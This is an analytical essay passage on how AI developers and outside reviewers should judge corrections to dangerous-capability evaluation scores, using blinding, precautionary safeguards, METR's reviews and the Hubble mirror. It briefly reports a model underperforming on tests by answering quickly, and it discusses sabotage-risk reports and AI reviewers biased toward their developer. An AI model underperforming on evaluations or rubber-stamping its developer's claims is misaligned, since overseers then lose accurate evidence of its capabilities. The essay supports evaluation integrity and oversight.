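Blind analysis uses a different order. Staff may look at the data, find problems and change their methods, but they can't see the result until they have finished. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) urged scientists in other fields to adopt the practice from physics. Christensen quotes their definition, which requires researchers to complete every decision about the analysis and debug every program before anyone reveals the relevant results.

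A program can hide the result by adding a secret number to it, or by shuffling the labels so that nobody knows which group is which. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, this takes at least two parties, a data manager who hides the result and an analyst who chooses the method. Unlike preregistration, this approach does not require the analyst to foresee every problem. An analyst who discovers halfway through that a tenth of the files are corrupt can decide what to do about them without knowing which group the decision will favour.

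The OPERA physicists worked this way before they announced their faster-than-light neutrinos. They first analysed the data with an outdated set of timing delays from 2006, so the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 1,048 nanoseconds early, a figure no one could interpret. They put in the current delays only when the analysis was finished, which left the 60.7 nanoseconds. The blinding stopped them from adjusting the analysis to get the result they expected. It could not reveal a loose connector that nobody suspected, which they found only after everyone had seen the result. Blinding protects only the choices people know they are making, so even careful teams will have to make some late corrections.

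### Blinding an AI evaluation

A developer could blind much of the work on a capability test with little new equipment. Someone outside the evaluation team collects answers from the new model and five older ones, removes the model names and shuffles the answers. Auditors check the questions, the answer key, the grader and the logs, and record each correction with their reasons. Nobody sees the scores until a program has applied the corrections to all six models. The auditors can't examine the concerning results harder than the reassuring ones, because they don't know which are which.

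Gringras did something similar on a small scale, removing signs of the model and the software setup before the AI judge scored the answers. About 81% of the answers did not need this step, because a fixed rule matched them to an answer key.

Auditors may still recognise the new model because it writes in a distinctive way or gives better answers. The developer can measure this by asking them to guess which model is new. If they guess correctly much more often than one time in six, the blinding has failed, and the developer should report that.

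Blinding is less effective for tests of this kind than it is in physics. A physicist looking at a shifted result often can't tell which correction would bring it closer to what she expects, but a developer knows that lower scores are more convenient, even when a program hides the actual number. Blinding therefore removes the temptation to keep searching until 64 becomes 61, but not the temptation to make the grader stricter in general. Mixing in answers from human virologists would help, because a grader that is too strict will fail those too.

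Developers could also measure whether their staff search as hard for errors that raise a score as for errors that lower it. In September 2010, the physicists who run the LIGO gravitational wave detectors secretly added a fake signal to their data. The collaboration analysed it and drafted a paper before learning in March 2011 that it was not real. An AI developer could similarly plant 40 wrong entries in an answer key, 20 that raise the new model's score and 20 that lower it. If the staff found 18 of the entries that raised the score and 9 of those that lowered it, the developer would know that they were roughly twice as likely to catch errors that raised the score, and that their corrections would therefore tend to lower it.

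Some evidence is hard to blind. Anthropic based its biology verdict for Mythos 5.1 mainly on the judgment of experts who had worked with the model and knew which model it was. The experts could at least have worked with two unnamed models, one older, and rated both.

### While the answer is in doubt

A developer that has found a flaw but not yet repeated the test has to decide what to do in the meantime. One rule is to treat the model as having crossed the threshold until a corrected test indicates otherwise.

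On the earlier figures, voiding a pass leaves the probability of the capability at 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. Strict safeguards are then worth keeping if going without them on a dangerous model would do more than four times as much harm as keeping them on a harmless one. A fail on a sound retest lowers the odds to 1 to 36, which raises that threshold to 36 times. This rule is therefore right if the ratio of harms is between 4 and 36. If the ratio is higher, as it may well be for biological weapons, one reassuring retest is not enough to justify lifting the safeguards.

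Anthropic followed a rule of this kind with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing its previous model, the company decided to put stricter protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to start finding their faults. After this decision, Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to dangerous weapons, and some outside testers thought it was different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic still had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections when it released the model, but it applied them anyway. It thought the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was not close to needing them.

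Under the policy then in force, as Anthropic described it, a model needed the higher protections unless the company had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic also said that it might remove the protections from Opus 4 if later tests showed that the model had not crossed the threshold.

Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and uses a computer, as "High" for biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. On ten questions that needed a thorough literature search, the model got four right, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, but it did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together cross it. This reasoning is sound because it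 avoids the common mistake of comparing each model only with the last one. A developer that does so may find every step too small to matter and not notice when its models cross the threshold.

The precaution also meant that OpenAI had nothing to lose by casting doubt on a reassuring result, since it was applying the safeguards anyway. During outside testing, the agent did worse than o3 on two sets of questions. It apparently began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of carrying out long searches, and OpenAI reported this as a likely reason for the low scores. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing suspicious prompts and sending possibly unsafe requests to experts for review.

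Anthropic did much the same in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1. It thought the underlying model was close to the higher of its two cyber thresholds but had not crossed it, and chose safeguards as if the model had. Someone who believes the model had already crossed that threshold can reject the assessment and still accept the choice of safeguards.

The rule has drawbacks. Anthropic expected its classifiers for Opus 4 to block some legitimate requests and to require a moderate amount of extra computing. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 was only about as good at cyber tasks as the older Opus 4.8 when it handed suspicious requests to that model. Network defenders therefore lose Fable 5.1's additional cyber ability along with attackers.

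Doubt can also last from one model to the next. OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary rating at release, again without definitive evidence. A company that already has the safeguards running may have little reason to pay for a better test, so the rule works best if it includes a date by which the developer will run one.

The rule gives developers less reason to explain a result away if the safeguards are light enough for them to tolerate. A default of a long pause, or of security that nobody knows how to build, gives them a strong reason never to admit any doubt.

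### Fixed lines or overall risk

The second problem was part of why Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. GovAI explains that under the old version, crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly measures or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. Anthropic also said that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

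Opus 4.6, released earlier that month, had shown how ambiguous they could be. The old policy's test was whether a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, but Anthropic asked its staff whether the model was more likely than not to reach it. Mowshowitz correctly objected that the policy required ruling the threshold out, and that someone who put the chance at 10% had not done so.

The new policy dropped that threshold, which was a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job. The new threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The policy also shifted the emphasis from fixed thresholds to a published argument about overall risk, in reports due every three to six months.

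There is a good case for assessing overall risk instead of applying a fixed threshold, because a threshold can make a small correction decisive. In the virus-question example, four points out of a hundred decided which safeguards the model got, and a team in that position will look very hard for four points. In an assessment of overall risk, the same four points would change the conclusion only slightly, as they should.

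But a motivated reading of the evidence is harder to catch if no particular result was ever going to change the decision. The company can still make every choice that Gelman and Loken worried about, and it also chooses how to weigh one kind of evidence against another. GovAI notes that the reports still rely largely on the company's own account, and that without the old commitment to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. GovAI's writers still came to view the change more favourably, because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises that the company would not follow in practice.

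Before each round of tests, Anthropic could state how much a high or low score would change its risk estimate. It would then have made a commitment that can be checked, while keeping most of the advantages of judging overall risk.

The timing of the policy change should be examined in the same way as the timing of a correction. Anthropic removed a threshold within weeks of reporting that it could barely rule out that a model had crossed it. That doesn't make its reasons bad, and it kept its existing safeguards. But the change log in a later version of Anthropic's policy lists four more revisions between April and July 2026. Anyone checking whether a model crossed a threshold now needs a fourth date, the day the threshold's current wording was adopted.

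## Confirmation by people outside the developer

The fifth mark of an honest correction is that people outside the developer confirm the flaw. They can often check the other four marks too. Those who have seen the answer key, the logs and the dated records can work out when staff found the flaw and which models they regraded, while readers of a system card have to take the developer's word for both.

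### Independence of interest, data and method

A reviewer is independent in interest if she gains nothing when the correction stands. She is independent in data if she makes her own observations, for example by running the model on her own questions, instead of rereading the developer's. She is independent in method if she uses a different kind of test, so that a fault in the developer's test would not affect hers. A reviewer can be independent in some of these ways but not others. If a rival company's engineer runs the developer's faulty grader on new answers, he is independent in interest and data but not in method, and the grader's fault will affect his results too.

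Suppose a competent reviewer confirms 80% of real flaws and mistakenly confirms 20% of imaginary ones. Her confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If a reader initially gives a claimed flaw an even chance of being real, one confirmation raises the probability to 0.80. If a second reviewer investigates separately and also confirms the flaw, the ratios multiply to 16, and the probability rises to 0.94.

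Now suppose the second reviewer only reads the first one's summary. A clear summary will probably persuade her whether or not it is right, say 98% of the time if the flaw is real and 95% if it isn't. Her agreement then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.03, so the probability that the flaw is real stays at about 0.80. A developer could truthfully write "two external reviewers agreed" in either case.

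Two reviewers may also work separately but from the same logs. Suppose half of each reviewer's mistaken confirmations come from logs that would mislead anyone, and the other half from the reviewer's own errors. Two confirmations then have a combined ratio of about 5.8, instead of the 16 they would have if the reviewers' errors were independent. Adding more reviewers can't raise the ratio above 10, because the logs mislead all of them one time in ten.

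A confirmation is weaker evidence when the reviewer has an interest in the outcome. If a reviewer who hopes the company will hire her again confirms 95% of real flaws and 60% of imaginary ones, she is only about 1.6 times as likely to confirm a real flaw as an imaginary one.

### How METR reviewed a risk report

In spring 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued there that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was the survey of sixteen staff.

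METR found that the survey's wording may have encouraged low answers, and it could not have done so without access that other outsiders lacked. Anthropic gave a small METR team a private supplement containing the survey questions, details of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. In correspondence, Anthropic also shared examples of the model's mistakes. From an earlier review, METR had answers to more than two dozen questions and a version of another report with five passages that Anthropic had removed before publication.

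Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and METR began its official review on 6 March. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. METR (2026) published them on 8 May, after customers had been using the model for about three months. A review on this schedule can correct the public record and influence the next decision, but it comes too late to affect the release.

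Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review. It had a nondisclosure agreement with METR and could remove sensitive information from the review, though it removed nothing. METR described the general veto as part of a pilot and said it wanted future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information.

A company's power to veto publication need not weaken a favourable review as evidence. Suppose a reviewer reaches a favourable verdict on 80% of sound reports and 20% of unsound ones. If the company vetoes every unfavourable review, a published favourable one still has a likelihood ratio of 4, because the veto doesn't create any favourable verdicts. But if the company commissions three separate reviews and publishes only the favourable ones, at least one will appear for 99% of sound reports and 49% of unsound ones. Readers who see one and know nothing of the others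 should then give it a ratio of only about 2.

The best protection against a veto is for people to know that a review is under way, so that they notice if it never appears. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that its review was under way. The possibility of a veto might still make reviewers soften their criticism, which would make their praise weaker evidence, but METR's published criticism was not especially soft.

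The developer may also decide whether a review happens at all. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but did not. He thinks it should at least request one next time.

METR wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one of the report as it expected Anthropic to revise it. It expected Anthropic to make the correction about the participant who had never directly answered the key question, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements that participants had to imagine. In the second version, METR therefore dropped one significant issue and one minor one, and no longer objected to how Anthropic presented its evidence.

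METR recommended that readers use the original version of its review. This was sensible, because someone who read only the corrected report and the milder review would not learn that the report had needed correcting. Both versions of the review included METR's larger objections, which were to Anthropic's reasoning.

### A true conclusion from inadequate evidence

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough to show this. With that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

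METR doubted the survey because its own earlier trials with software developers had made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work. Anthropic had also argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR agreed, but was uncertain whether this was enough to call the risk low, because AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. For example, models might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results, while people only chose the direction.

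Other evidence persuaded METR. Its own tests indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model substantially automating a field where that would be dangerous. This evidence shared neither data nor method with the survey, so the survey's flaws could not have affected it.

METR thus confirmed Anthropic's conclusion without endorsing the argument for it. Outsiders can likewise confirm a corrected result without endorsing the reasoning behind the correction. Even if outside virologists had found that the launch-date team was right about its model, the same reasoning could lead the team to release a dangerous model next time.

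Outside reviewers should say separately whether the flaw is real, how much it changes the result, and whether the evidence as a whole supports the developer's conclusion. "External experts agreed with our assessment" could refer to any of these.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Developers cannot have this kind of evidence when they decide whether to release a model. Weeks without an incident are also much better evidence against harms that would appear early and often than against a single attack that might take a year to prepare.

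### The Hubble telescope's mirror

Several tests of the Hubble Space Telescope disagreed, and the staff believed the wrong one. NASA launched the telescope on 24 April 1990 and announced two months later that it could not focus properly. The main mirror, 2.4 metres across, was too flat towards its edge. According to NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), written by a board under Lew Allen, the error was about 0.4 of a wavelength of light, ten times the specified limit.

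The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had polished the mirror using a null corrector, an optical device that serves as a template for the shape. It had two small mirrors and a lens. The lens had to be positioned to within a hundredth of a millimetre, but it was 1.3 millimetres too far from one of the mirrors. The staff polished the big mirror until it matched the template almost perfectly, which gave it the wrong shape.

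Two other instruments showed the error before launch. Staff used one, which imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror, to align the equipment. When it showed a distortion that should not have been there, they blamed the instrument. The other was a second null corrector, made only of lenses, which they used to measure the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror. It showed a distortion in the mirror, but they dismissed the reading because they thought this device was less precise than the main one.

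Perkin-Elmer wanted an accuracy of 0.01 of a wavelength, which it believed only its main instrument could provide. Allen's board found that the instrument that imitated a perfect mirror was accurate to 0.14 of a wavelength and the second null corrector to 0.02. The mirror's error was about three times the first instrument's margin of error and twenty times the second's. The instruments' imprecision would have been a good reason to ignore a small disagreement, but it could not explain one this large.

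The staff should have concluded that at least one instrument was badly wrong, and then asked which. Either the main instrument was faulty, which would explain both unwelcome readings, or both of the others were. If each of the three had an independent 5% chance of a fault that would produce the readings the staff saw, the first explanation was 19 times as likely as the second. Even if the staff had given the main instrument only a 0.5% chance of such a fault, a tenth of the chance for each of the others, the first explanation would still have been almost twice as likely.

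They could have measured the position of the lens again instead of settling this by calculation. Perkin-Elmer never did so after assembling the instrument. It had designed the instrument to allow such checks, but the measuring rod for the lens had become too long to fit without taking the instrument apart. The board thought a two-piece rod would have solved this. Eastman Kodak had made a spare mirror using different instruments, and either the mirror or those instruments could have served as a check.

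The project was over budget and behind schedule, and at one point faced cancellation. Some people in the Perkin-Elmer division that made the mirror were deeply worried by the conflicting readings and told their managers, but nobody told anyone outside the division. The board thought that the designer of the null correctors would probably not have discounted the readings, but the company's designers did not keep track of how the division used their instruments. In this case, the company's own designers could have provided independent confirmation without involving another company.

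The board could establish the cause eight years later because the equipment was still in place and unused. A reading from 1990 matched one from 1982 almost exactly. The board measured the lens's position both optically and mechanically, and each time found it about 1.3 millimetres out of place. It calculated that an error of this size would account in detail for the blurring in the telescope's pictures. As with OPERA's loose connector, the flaw was real, in the right direction and large enough to explain the result. An AI developer can similarly keep the original test, the logs and a snapshot of the model so that outsiders can repeat the measurement.

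A developer also shouldn't dismiss an outside group's test just because it is cruder than the developer's own. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of the tasks in the developer's large test and 80% of the 25 tasks in the outside group's. The smaller test has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so its size can't explain a gap of 60 points. Either the two tests measure different things or one of them is broken, and the developer should find out which before relying on either.

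### What outsiders need to see

Few outsiders will ever get METR's access, so most have to judge a correction from what the developer publishes. The developer should publish at least six things. For the first history of the virus questions, in which the virologists checked the answer key early, they might look like this:

| What the developer publishes | Entry for the virus questions |
|---|---|
| Original score | 64 out of 100, with stricter safeguards from 62 |
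| The flaw | Eight wrong entries in the answer key, each identified |
| Who found it, and when | Two virologists, who began a week before the first run and had not seen any model's answers |
| Every result affected | All models that had taken the test |
| Scores before and after | New model, 64 and 60; last year's model, 61 and 63 |
| What would have changed the conclusion | A score of 62 or more on a fresh set of questions would mean keeping the stricter safeguards |

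The team with the launch date could fill in the first two rows just as well. But it would have to admit in the third row that somebody opened the answer key because of the score, and in the fourth that it had regraded only one model.

The scores before and after a change of method matter because the change can have a very large effect. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 for a model on a test of AI research, then raised it to about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts instead of one.

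Developers often don't say what results would change their conclusions. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, but it did not explain what result would show that they had reached that point. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that the model lacked dangerous capabilities in this area, without saying what results would have led it to conclude otherwise. Readers therefore can't tell whether these conclusions depended on the results.

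*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and elsewhere. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria. One criterion requires the developer to state what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion. For full marks, the developer must also state whether it registered this interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

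In a model answer, an imaginary developer tells the British and American government institutes, before testing, that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points. The developer may still change its interpretation later, but it must say so openly.

To help readers judge a correction, developers should also report how long staff had to consider the results before release, which has sometimes been only hours or days, and whether anyone seriously disagreed about what the results meant. At Perkin-Elmer, a rule requiring such disagreements to be reported might have brought the worried staff's objections to people who could assess them.

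STREAM also addresses the excuse that the details are too dangerous to publish. It lets a developer leave out a sensitive question or method if the developer shows it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about it. The same arrangement would work for a flaw in a question that is too dangerous to publish.

The standard covers how well a developer reports its tests, not whether the tests or conclusions are sound. It also has no criterion for corrections. A developer could meet all 28 criteria without mentioning that an earlier version of the score was higher, or that a staff member found the flaw the day after seeing that score. The six rows above would fit well as additional criteria.

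Some developers already list corrections in the change logs of their system cards. Anthropic noted in the log for Claude Mythos Preview that it had corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of the group's report. The entry lists the sections changed but not what the card had got wrong. In the log for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic recorded fixing the number in a figure's caption. Recording even trivial changes is good, but readers need to see the old and new findings side by side to tell which ones are trivial. Anthropic did print both scores when it corrected Opus 4.6's BrowseComp result.

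### An AI model as the reviewer

A developer can also ask an AI model to check its work, as Anthropic did when it had Claude Mythos 5 check the system card for Claude Opus 5. A model can read thousands of transcripts in the time a person takes to read a few, so it could do in hours much of the work that takes an outside group weeks.

But this kind of review is not very independent. Anthropic trained both models, so they may share blind spots, and the reviewer sees only the material the company supplies. Its training may also have inclined it to accept the company's reasoning, even though it has no financial stake in the company. If a model endorses 95% of sound corrections and 70% of unsound ones, its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4.

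AI reviewers are more useful for checking consistency. A model could compare every figure in a system card with the logs, or list all the older results that share a newly discovered flaw. Such a check might have shown that the limits Anthropic cited for its September influence-campaign test applied equally to the July one. People can verify these findings themselves, so they don't need to trust the reviewer.

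An AI reviewer also has an advantage over a human one because the developer can measure its error rates instead of guessing them. The developer could give the model 200 corrections, half of them unsound, and count how many of each kind it endorses. Outsiders should choose the corrections, because the developer may overlook the same mistakes as its model. A model from another company would probably miss somewhat different mistakes, but the two models would still not be fully independent if the companies trained them on much of the same text.

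### The auditors that six companies agreed to hire

Outside checking may soon become more common. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team that checks these controls. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess whether the controls work. An independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

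According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed on 3 December to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

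The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to check, and the standards will be the companies' own. Their task is also broader than confirming a correction, so an auditor could find that a company runs its tests and reports the results to the right people without asking whether staff had good reason to discount a particular score. But the controls are supposed to monitor capabilities, so an audit could reasonably include how staff correct capability results.

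The companies will hire the auditors, who may want to keep them as clients. This problem is familiar from financial auditing and is a reason to look closely at the contracts. An auditor who can see only the corrections the company selects, and needs permission to publish, gives outsiders little extra assurance. It would be much better if the auditor could randomly choose, say, ten concerning results and ten reassuring ones, and examine all twenty equally hard. This would also reveal whether the company's staff had looked for flaws in only one kind of result.

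### Outsiders who favour alarm

Developers can object that outsiders have interests too. A group that warns about dangerous AI may get more donations and attention if models seem dangerous, and a rival may welcome a delay to a competitor's release. Reviewers with such interests might reject good corrections, which would make their judgment as unreliable as the developer's.

A reviewer with a known bias can still provide useful evidence. Suppose a reviewer who favours alarm endorses only 50% of sound corrections, but also only 5% of unsound ones. Her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 10, compared with 4 for the neutral reviewer described earlier. Her objection is weaker evidence than a neutral reviewer's, because it raises the odds that a correction is unsound by a factor of only 1.9, compared with 4. If METR has any interest in alarm, its agreement that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk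 is more convincing, and its criticism of the survey somewhat less so.

Readers can also judge outsiders' corrections by the same signs as developers' corrections. METR's correction of its time horizons does quite well on these. It lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6, which an organisation that wanted to alarm people would have had a reason to leave alone.

Other critics should meet the same standard. If an outside group dismisses a low score on an influence-campaign test because the targets were simulated, it should have raised the same doubt about Mythos 5.1's high score.
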